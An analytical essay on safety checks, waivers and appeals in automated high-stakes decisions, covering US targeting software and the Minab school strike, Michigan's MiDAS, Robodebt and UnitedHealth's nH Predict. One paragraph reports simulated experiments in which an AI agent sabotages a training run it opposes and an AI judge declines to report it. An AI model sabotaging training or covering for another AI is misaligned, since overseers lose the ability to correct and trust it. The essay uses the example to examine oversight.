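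Benefits agencies and armed forces could scale the strictness of their checks to the harm a mistake would cause, as few ordinary software teams do. They could also adopt a rule Zietsman describes for tools used in aviation certification. If the conditions of use change, the tool loses its approval unless the applicant can show that the new conditions are equivalent. An agency with matching software approved for one payroll database would then need fresh evidence before using it on another. The Boeing case suggests why this matters. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways.

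The first difficulty is that these methods suit conventional code better than machine learning. Khlaaf points out that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers can't infer its behaviour from its design. She also argues that nobody can yet quantify the failures of AI systems, including ethical failures, as engineers do for industrial controls or as Google does for its services. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) agrees that conventional safety standards have failed to address the distinctive features of such software. The aviation industry is working on this, and Zietsman reports that a European standards body aims to finish the first dedicated standard for AI in aviation in December 2026.

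Even under a better standard, engineers would need to be able to describe the hazard in advance. They can do this for bombing the wrong building, and an air force should apply these methods to its navigation, maps and lists of protected sites. But a weapon that hits the right building also kills people, as intended. Whether that is justified depends on who is inside and what the attack would achieve. Khlaaf and Myers West describe safety engineering as concerned with harms or failures that arise while pursuing a system's purpose, "not the intent itself". Khlaaf's earlier paper also included harm caused by the purpose, but even on that wider view, a commander can't determine from a hazard analysis whether a particular attack is justified.

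Someone also has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, but thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk and others should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers now set such limits themselves. An agency that chose its own acceptable rate of wrongful stops would have the same conflict of interest, and its backlog would make that conflict worse.

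Strict regimes can also give way to a demand for speed. Kroll and colleagues write that the USS Scorpion is the only vessel covered by SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for submarine hulls, that has been lost in an accident. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to return it to service faster.

### Errors that courts and hospitals accept

We keep courts and hospitals open even though courts convict innocent people and surgeons lose patients. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty, so some verdicts will be wrong. A cancer screening programme must choose a cut-off that will miss some tumours. In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court openly weighed the risk of wrong decisions against the cost of holding more hearings. If these institutions can accept a rate of error, it isn't obvious why a benefits agency can't.

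Accepting that errors will happen is different from budgeting for them. The difference matters when someone discovers an error while the total is still within expectations. A software team with plenty of its error budget left may leave a minor bug alone and work on a new feature. A court that learns it has convicted the wrong man can't justify keeping him in prison by saying that it has made few mistakes this year. A hospital that had unusually few deaths in March isn't entitled to operate less carefully in April.

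Medicine also differs in that a patient normally agrees to an operation and hopes to be healthier afterwards. The claimant never agreed to the matching software, and she gains nothing when the agency stops payments faster.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because courts and hospitals also give up some accuracy for speed. Busy courts encourage guilty pleas, and hospitals shorten appointments to reduce waiting lists. Matching software needs a cut-off, and any cut-off will produce some wrong matches. The agency should estimate how many, if only to plan for enough reviewers and appeals. It could also set a limit on errors and stop using the software if errors exceed it. But it should still investigate and correct every error it finds below that limit, and it shouldn't check less after a month with few errors.

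### Which controls to keep

*The Semi-Executable Stack* (Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping an old engineering practice if it reflects a lasting principle, and redesigning it if it only compensates for a constraint that no longer exists. The suggestion was made for AI-assisted software development, but the distinction is useful here too.

Separation of duties carries over unchanged from software to decisions that kill or remove rights, because it doesn't depend on rollback, customers or profit. Gates that the person proposing a decision can't open and signed records of which software version produced a recommendation also carry over unchanged. Gates are much older than software. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 recommendation, from a text on factory safety, to build machines so that a worker must complete the essential safety step before continuing the task. Automated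 tests carry over for plain facts such as dates of birth, and an agency can add a test after every failure it finds, as a software team would.

Separation of duties requires a second party who is independent of the first. DeBardeleben describes simulated experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the agent's actions and declined to report them because it shared the objection. An air force could run into the same problem if it had one language model propose targets and a similar one approve them.

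Shadow running, in which the system processes real cases but nobody acts on its output, should replace staged release for strikes, and probably for detention. When a benefits agency rolls back faulty software, it also has to find and repay everyone the fault affected. The agency needs to audit closed cases at random, and it should hear from claimants as well as staff when it reviews incidents.

DORA's advice to replace outside approval boards with peer review inside the team also looks weaker here. Software teams can often tell within days that a colleague approved a bad change. A benefits office needs outside review more, because it may never find out that a reviewer approved a bad decision, and its reviewers all work to the same targets.

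An agency can keep the error budget's rule that halts releases after too many errors, but not its permission to use up the remaining allowance. A strike cannot be rolled back. Feldt and colleagues accept that some deployments of AI agents "should not happen yet", for example where failures are catastrophic and irreversible or where nobody can build the necessary controls. Whether this applies to targeting software depends on how well the checks before a strike work when commanders want more targets.

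## Military targeting and checks that can be waived or dismantled

Before an armed force bombs a building, several people should check that it is a lawful target. Each check takes time that a commander might prefer to spend on the next target, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. It therefore matters who can skip these checks and who can close the offices that do them.

### From a nomination to an assessment

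Suppose an analyst nominates a building as a target because satellite images show trucks unloading ammunition there. Other analysts then look for recent evidence that the building is still a weapons store, check its coordinates against lists of protected sites such as hospitals, and estimate how many civilians an attack might harm. A military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be lawful, and a commander with the necessary authority approves or rejects it.

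After the strike, analysts assess what it hit. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, describes three stages of this assessment in the US. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the strike damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission.

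Most of the steps before the strike depend on the same record, so they are not independent safeguards. Only verification requires anyone to look at the target again. If the record describes a school as a weapons store, even a competent lawyer will assess the legality of bombing a weapons store, and the estimate of civilian deaths will be far too low because it leaves out the children. Separation of duties doesn't help much either if the commander who approves the target reads the same file as the analyst who proposed it.

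The US military's main decision support system for this work is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises an account by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in which Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that the military also used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in its war with Iran. The software therefore affects both the choice of targets and the planning of attacks. It may also affect verification, if analysts check a target against a picture that repeats the old database entry.

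In the US military, "positive identification" means being sure enough of what a target is before striking it. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the Joint Staff had not standardised how certain a commander must be. The Joint Staff replied that its task had only been to standardise the terminology. Either way, one commander can still accept evidence that another would reject, which makes the check easy to pass in a hurry.

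### A strategy that measures speed

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). He ordered the chief digital and AI office to set metrics for "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time" in seven leading projects, with monthly reports to the deputy secretary. One project develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The office must also rank other AI efforts by speed and impact, and arrange for the forces to get new commercial models within 30 days of public release. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and how much it affects the mission. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

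Most of these metrics concern how fast the department adopts software, and none sets a quota for strikes. "Mission impact" could include avoiding mistakes, depending on how officials define it. But the unclassified memo contains no measure of wrong targets or harm to civilians. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, Hegseth has raised the reward for speed, so care has to depend on people's professionalism or on some other reward.

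Hegseth also lists "blockers" that the department must eliminate, including testing, certification, and authorisations to operate (the approvals software needs before it can run on military systems). A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. According to Air University, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

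Some of these barriers should probably be removed. If one military office has already approved a program's security, a second office may learn little by repeating the work, and Hegseth wants offices to accept each other's approvals. But the board has to distinguish a redundant form from a test that would have found a fault. Unlike the OMB memo, Hegseth's memo doesn't require a written risk assessment or yearly renewal for each waiver. The under secretary who establishes the board also receives the monthly reports on speed.

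### What commanders gain from speed

The military case for speed is serious. A mobile missile launcher can fire and leave before a slow process approves an attack on it, and its missiles may kill civilians. In the first hours of a war, destroying launchers and command posts can also prevent retaliation. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said in March that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Software that sorts intelligence quickly could also leave analysts more time to verify targets.

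Hegseth also argues from competition, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Under Secretary Michael promising to match the pace of the American AI industry. If a rival adopts better systems first, careful testing at home won't protect soldiers from them. This argument is quite persuasive for software that schedules repairs or translates documents, where the department can fix mistakes quickly.

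The case for speed is weaker for targeting, partly because more strikes don't necessarily win a war. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He also said the people reviewing targets had very little time for each one.

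The need for speed also varies between targets, since a launcher may be gone in twenty minutes while a building will still be there tomorrow. A commander can reasonably argue that the people or weapons inside a building might leave once the war starts, which is a reason to verify the building before then.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during school hours. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that President Trump had at first blamed Iran without giving evidence.

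Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials, who broadly agree that the US was using old information. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, satellite images showed a separate entrance to the school and a fence between it and the base, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, says that US analysts noted changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, where the site was still listed as a Guard facility.

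The details are less consistent. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report in which one source said the military had identified the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby. NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. Those images would date from about 2019, but NDTV describes a 2018 commercial image showing a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The military's images may have been older than reported, or perhaps nobody recognised what they showed.

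CNN, citing three people familiar with the decisions, reported on 7 July that the military's own software for developing targets had warned about the old data (summarised in Aydogan 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). The software displayed alerts when a record needed to be verified again, and senior commanders set these alerts aside to move quickly. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" and said it contributed directly to the strike, according to Straight Arrow News. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

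Analysts had started with mobile and more threatening sites and had not reached every fixed one when the war began. That order was sensible because launchers move, but the use of a building can also change. If CNN's sources are right, the worse mistake was approving strikes on sites that analysts hadn't reached. The New York Times (2026) noted in March that officials sometimes don't verify information in unusually fast-moving situations, such as the start of a war.

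A gate would have kept the site off the strike list until an analyst had confirmed from a recent image what it was used for, but commanders could dismiss these alerts. Given the football pitch and the painted walls, that check might have taken only a few minutes. It is unclear whether the commanders had the authority to dismiss the alerts, which would make the dismissal a waiver rather than a bypass.

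Reports of the number of deaths vary considerably.

| Origin of the count | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in March (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | At least 175 | "Many" |
| NPR, in March (OPB) | At least 165 | Not stated |
| Iranian state media, in July (Cohen) | 182 | 168 |
| Amnesty International (Straight Arrow News) | 156 | 120 |
| Drop Site News (WBOI) | At least 156 | 120 |

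Bloomberg's figures of more than 150 dead and at least 123 children are close to Amnesty's. Iranian state media's count of children alone is higher than Amnesty's total. Drop Site's count is more credible than an unexplained official one because its reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, but it may not be independent of Amnesty's.

### Did AI cause the strike?

*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (Bloomberg, carried by The Straits Times in October) says Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. But in March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. The New Indian Express says the available reporting doesn't establish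 that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

These accounts are compatible, because people can rely too much on software that works as designed. It is harder to determine whether the strike would have happened without AI, since an analyst who trusted the same database could have nominated the same site by hand. AI might still have contributed by letting the military prepare more targets than staff had time to verify, or through automation bias, if staff trusted Maven's output more than they would have trusted a colleague's. The public evidence is not enough to establish that AI played a causal role.

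Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent it. For example, Maven could block a nomination when the newest image of the site is more than a year old, a feature that would be easier to build than most of what Maven does.

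### An assessment that nobody ordered

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the damage assessment indicated that the US was responsible. Cohen's sources said that the military would almost always order the third stage immediately after such a strike, but as of early July it had not. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the interviews from a separate investigation, while US commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. An incident review loses most of its value when the people still doing the work cannot see it.

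A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the case needed a body outside Central Command and the agencies involved. That concern is reasonable, since the Defense Intelligence Agency's own work was in question, but one of Cohen's sources said the investigation and the third stage could have gone ahead at the same time.

The same source suggested a different motive, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn*. Senior officials supposedly wanted to avoid another embarrassment after a third-stage assessment in 2025 contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director lost his job. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but any analyst who remembered the dismissal would have a reason to keep an assessment vague.

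The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to Cohen. In May, Cooper said the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The official who spoke to Cohen in July attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. In October, Bloomberg's sources said advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

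A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. A fixed date would be harder to avoid, because the Pentagon could postpone this deadline indefinitely by saying, as it did in July and October, that the investigation is still going on.

### A programme that stopped without a decision

The Pentagon already had a programme to prevent mistakes like the one at Minab. In August 2022, it published an action plan on civilian harm with 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be completed by the end of September 2025. The plan covered training to challenge assumptions about targets, better information on the civilians near them, a shared database of incidents, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise commands.

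The inspector general's office published its report on this work in May 2026, but the evaluation ran from October 2024 to September 2025, so it can't be used to determine what went wrong at Minab. According to the report's main text, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four by February 2025, although an appendix gives the figures as six and five. The department had fully implemented none of them by the deadline.

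Ordinary mismanagement caused some of the delay. Fourteen or fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee didn't establish which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years into the plan. It tracked progress with a tool that relied on offices to report their own work, and an official admitted the data was incomplete and inaccurate. Testers found the incident database unusable.

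In February 2025, the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and the department's instruction on civilian harm. As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision on either proposal. But the steering committee had stopped meeting, the Army had cut off money for the database and for training in challenging assumptions, and many of the specialists had left or moved to other jobs. An official at one command told the evaluators that the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. Another didn't want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change.

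A proposal achieved much of what a formal decision to abolish the programme would have, but without a date, a signature or reasons that Congress could challenge. No official had to waive a particular check, because the people who would have carried it out were no longer there.

The law still requires the department to have a civilian-casualty policy and to run the centre. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General recommended a plan for complying, including the staff and tools needed. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, disagreed that the department needed a plan, replying that it had appointed the senior official the law requires and that the centre still had full-time staff. The office's evaluators answered that the law also requires the official to oversee compliance and gives the centre specific tasks. The Joint Staff said the department already complied with the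 law and disputed several findings, including the criticism of the steering committee. The evaluators said the Joint Staff gave them no new evidence.

ProPublica has reported on the scale of the department's cuts. According to Straight Arrow News, about 200 people once worked on civilian harm, and the administration eliminated around 90 per cent of the mission. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though it later refilled a few posts. Central Command says it takes the problem seriously, and it hosted a symposium on civilian harm in October.

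Naito's capacity condition suggests how much difference those nine people could have made. Ten people working twelve hours each could spend 7.2 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could spend about 43 seconds. This is only an illustration, because the team wouldn't have reviewed every target and planners prepared many targets before the war. Still, even the full team would have needed to start well before the first day, or concentrate on sites with old records.

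### How exceptions become routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the way organisations get used to ignoring warnings. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) studies the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had designed the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets to stay undamaged. When seals came back from early flights with burns, the engineers analysed the damage and decided that the risk was acceptable, and the flights continued. Each safe return made the next burn look less alarming. NASA eventually placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it before each flight that followed.

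Vaughan argues that these people mostly followed the rules and weren't reckless. Their idea of normal had changed in small steps, each of which looked reasonable given the one before. This makes waivers more dangerous than they appear individually. Someone who signs the tenth waiver compares it with the ninth, which caused no trouble, and may never look at the original reason for the rule.

Target databases are vulnerable to the same process. Suppose most records are overdue for verification, so nearly every target carries an alert. A commander who dismisses the alert and hits a real base learns that alerts don't mean much. A commander who hits the wrong building may learn the same thing if nobody fully assesses the strike afterward, whereas the shuttle engineers could at least examine the burned seals they got back.

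It is unknown whether dismissing alerts had become normal before Minab. CNN's sources describe commanders in a hurry at the start of a war, which could have been a single lapse. To show normalization, investigators would need to find that commanders had dismissed similar alerts for months or years and had given weaker reasons over time.

### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the military approved wide use of the system after checking a sample and finding it about 90 per cent accurate. After that, they said, officers often spent around 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person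 was a man.

The Israeli military denied this account, saying it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently to check that an attack would be lawful. Nobody outside the military can inspect the records that would show how long those examinations took.

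If the officers were right, a lack of reviewer time may not explain the 20 seconds. One of them described handling dozens of targets a day, but fifty targets at 20 seconds each would take less than 17 minutes. Perhaps other work filled the rest of the day, but the officers may have stopped expecting a longer review to change anything. If so, more reviewers wouldn't help much. The sample check would have been a poor substitute for reading individual files, since a 10 per cent error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked.

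### Limits on weapons and limits in contracts

The Pentagon's best-known rule on AI and lethal force is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version requires that these systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, though many people believe it does. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when there is an urgent military need.

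The directive would probably not have helped at Minab, because it regulates weapons and Maven is software that advises people. A commander who approves a target from Maven's list after a few seconds has formally exercised human judgment. The directive requires no minimum time or particular evidence for that judgment. It is also department policy, so the wording of Hegseth's memo seems to let the Barrier Removal Board waive parts of it. Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo, which could mean changing the directive.

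Companies that sell AI to the military can set their own limits on its use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In his memo, Hegseth called for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The dispute became public in February 2026. On February 27, the day before the Minab strike, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

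The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. No commander wants a supplier to object in the middle of an operation, and a company's executives aren't accountable to anyone for national defence. Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that the law hasn't caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The company was also better placed than most officers to know how its models fail.

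On the reported facts, neither limit would have stopped the strike on the school, because people approved the target. But a commander or waiver board can't suspend a contract alone, as they can the department's internal rules. A contract's weakness is that the department can switch to another supplier. Once every contract permits any lawful use, a supplier's terms can rule out only illegal uses, and the department's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide which uses are illegal.

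## Appeals as a check on benefit and insurance decisions

A person killed in an air strike can't contest the decision, but someone who loses a benefit or a place in a nursing home usually can. An appeal gives that person some power to enforce the rules, even when the staff handling the case would rather close it. It can correct the person's case and expose a fault that has harmed many others. But the record in Michigan and Australia suggests that an agency can lose appeals for years without correcting the fault.

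### How an appeal enforces a rule

In the disability case, an appeal works only if the agency's letter gives the woman reasons she can dispute, she files a challenge before the deadline, and someone independent can order the agency to pay. A successful appeal restores her income. For it to help anyone else, the agency must also find out why its software matched two people with the same name, fix the software, and look for other people it has wrongly matched.

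An agency that saves money by stopping payments has a reason to do every part of this badly, especially the search for similar cases. Paying the woman her arrears costs very little, but finding and repaying others like her could cost thousands of times as much, and most of them haven't complained.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using an automated system called MiDAS in October 2013. Michigan Public (2015) reported that officials said the system was saving money and rooting out fraud. A law professor who helped unemployed workers told the station that it had replaced human adjudicators. The agency also imposed stiff penalties on people it accused of fraud, so it stood to gain both from replacing staff and from finding a lot of fraud.

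By mid-2015, MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases. The state later reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong in 93 per cent of those it reviewed, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) put the number of people wrongly accused at more than 20,000. The true number may be higher because the review didn't cover every flagged case, but the error rate may be different for the cases it left out.

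Many of the accused never had a fair chance to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that the agency failed to give people proper notice in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a lawyer for the state disclosed in court that the agency had also run MiDAS on claims going back another six years. Someone accused over a claim from 2008 might have moved since and thrown away the pay records.

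The auditor found that only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Losing so often should have made the agency doubt its other findings too, but it kept the system running for nearly two years, until August 2015. Criticism was mounting by then, and some of the accused sued the same year. The agency moved away from automated findings, and its director went to another job. It is hard to tell which pressure led to the change. Gongwer, a political news service, noted years later that the state had never really explained what went wrong.

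Compensation took much longer. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. The approval came more than eight years after the automated findings stopped. The settlement averages roughly $6,700 per person and covers at most about one in seven of those wrongly accused.

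### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover overpayments from welfare recipients, some dating back to 2010. It relied heavily on income averaging. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses his job and lawfully claims benefits. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so he appears to have received A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing. The department then concludes that it overpaid him.

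To dispute the debt, he has to show what he really earned in each fortnight, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier. According to a passage of the Royal Commission's report reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia, the department's internal legal advice seems to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report income. The Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption". The assumption reversed the burden of proof, because the department could demand money without evidence about any particular fortnight.

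In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, found remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal. Her preface, reposted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", and the dishonesty and collusion that hid the legal problem.

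Some recipients appealed and won on this point. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous rulings against averaging by the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could obey it and still use averaging on everyone else. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. The government then announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone, and a court ruled the scheme unlawful the same year, about four years after it began and five years after the legal advice.

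The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). Mortgage Business reports that more than 400,000 people had debts raised against them, a higher count presumably because some never paid. No single error rate describes the scheme. Some recipients may have owed money, but averaging couldn't prove it, so every debt that rested on averaging alone lacked a proper basis.

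Many of Robodebt's savings never existed. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* has a chapter on the scheme's costs that covers "the unreality of its projected savings" and the cost of settling with its victims. The 2020 settlement came to A$1.2 billion.

A different rule about lost appeals might have ended Robodebt sooner. The rule could require an agency that loses several times on the same ground either to take the point to a higher court or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. The agency could try to avoid this by cancelling a debt whenever a recipient with a strong case appealed, so the rule would have to count those cancellations as losses.

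### Why the overturn rate misleads

An overturn rate is usually not a good estimate of the error rate, although the two were close in Michigan. People who appealed fraud findings there got 92 per cent of them overturned, and the state's own review found an error rate of 93 per cent.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrong. Ten people appeal and nine win. The overturn rate among appeals is 90 per cent, while the error rate among all denials is 20 per cent. A critic who presents the overturn rate as the error rate exaggerates the problem more than fourfold. The insurer can also mislead people by pointing out that it reversed fewer than 1 per cent of its denials, when the appeals corrected only 4.5 per cent of the errors and 191 wrong denials still stand.

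In practice, nobody would know the figure of 200. If every appeal reached the right answer, the nine wins show that nine of the appealed denials were wrong, and the one loss shows that one was right. The other 990 denials could all be right or all be wrong, so the total number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9 to 999.

The range narrows as more people appeal. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide government-funded cover, mostly to older people. Patients often need the insurer's approval before treatment. In June 2024, the 19 companies reviewed refused 12 per cent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which offer short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Patients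 and their providers appealed 18 per cent of the refusals and won 95 per cent of those appeals.

| Per 1,000 denials | Appealed | Overturned | Possible number of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10 | 9 | 9 to 999 |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 180 | 171 | 171 to 991 |

At least 17 per cent of these refusals were wrong, if the successful appeals deserved to succeed. Some may have succeeded only because a missing document turned up or because the insurer found it cheaper to give in. But insurers don't always give in. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that they overturned only 43 per cent of appealed refusals for rehabilitation hospitals and 36 per cent for long-term acute care hospitals.

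Even when appeals succeed this often, they do little to discourage wrong refusals. Medicare Advantage plans receive the same monthly amount however much care a patient uses, as the Medicare Rights Center explains, so they keep whatever they don't spend. KFF, a health policy organisation, puts the average payment for a skilled nursing stay in traditional Medicare at $16,000 in 2023. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a stay at that price, and the chance that the patient appeals and wins is

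0.18 × 0.95 = 0.171

The insurer then keeps, on average, (1 − 0.171) × $16,000, or about $13,300. To cancel that gain, the insurer would have to pay a penalty of about $78,000 for each appeal it lost, on top of the cost of the stay. These figures are rough because wrongly refused patients may appeal more often than others, and patients who go home too early may need expensive treatment later. Still, an insurer loses almost nothing by refusing first if losing an appeal only means paying what it already owed.

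HHS OIG recommended that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, address what was causing so many faulty refusals. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

### The nH Predict litigation

Half of the skilled nursing requests in that review went through naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group. It refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals on appeal. naviHealth also makes nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will need care.

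In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying for care. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reports their claim that the tool has a 90 per cent error rate. That figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were overturned, and the families also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If both numbers are right, about two in every 1,000 denials were appealed, and we can infer almost nothing about the other 998 from the results. naviHealth replied that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

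One of the patients, Dale Tetzloff, was recovering from a stroke. According to the complaint, as summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after 20 days in a nursing facility. His doctor had recommended 100 days. He appealed and coverage was extended to 40 days, but he still paid about $70,000 himself. An overturn rate would presumably count his appeal as a success, although it restored only 20 of the 80 missing days.

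HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the industry, describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target requiring staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm projected or risk discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. The company may have applied the target to averages, but even then an employee who often sided with the patient's doctor would have missed it.

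The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, according to testimony to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025). Its refusal rate for skilled nursing rose ninefold. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the tool may have contributed to these increases. But a UnitedHealth witness declared that naviHealth doesn't use it for rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, and Becker's reports that naviHealth refused 68 and 73 per cent of requests for those. If the witness is right, naviHealth could refuse a great deal of care without the tool, and banning it might change little as long as refusing care saves money.

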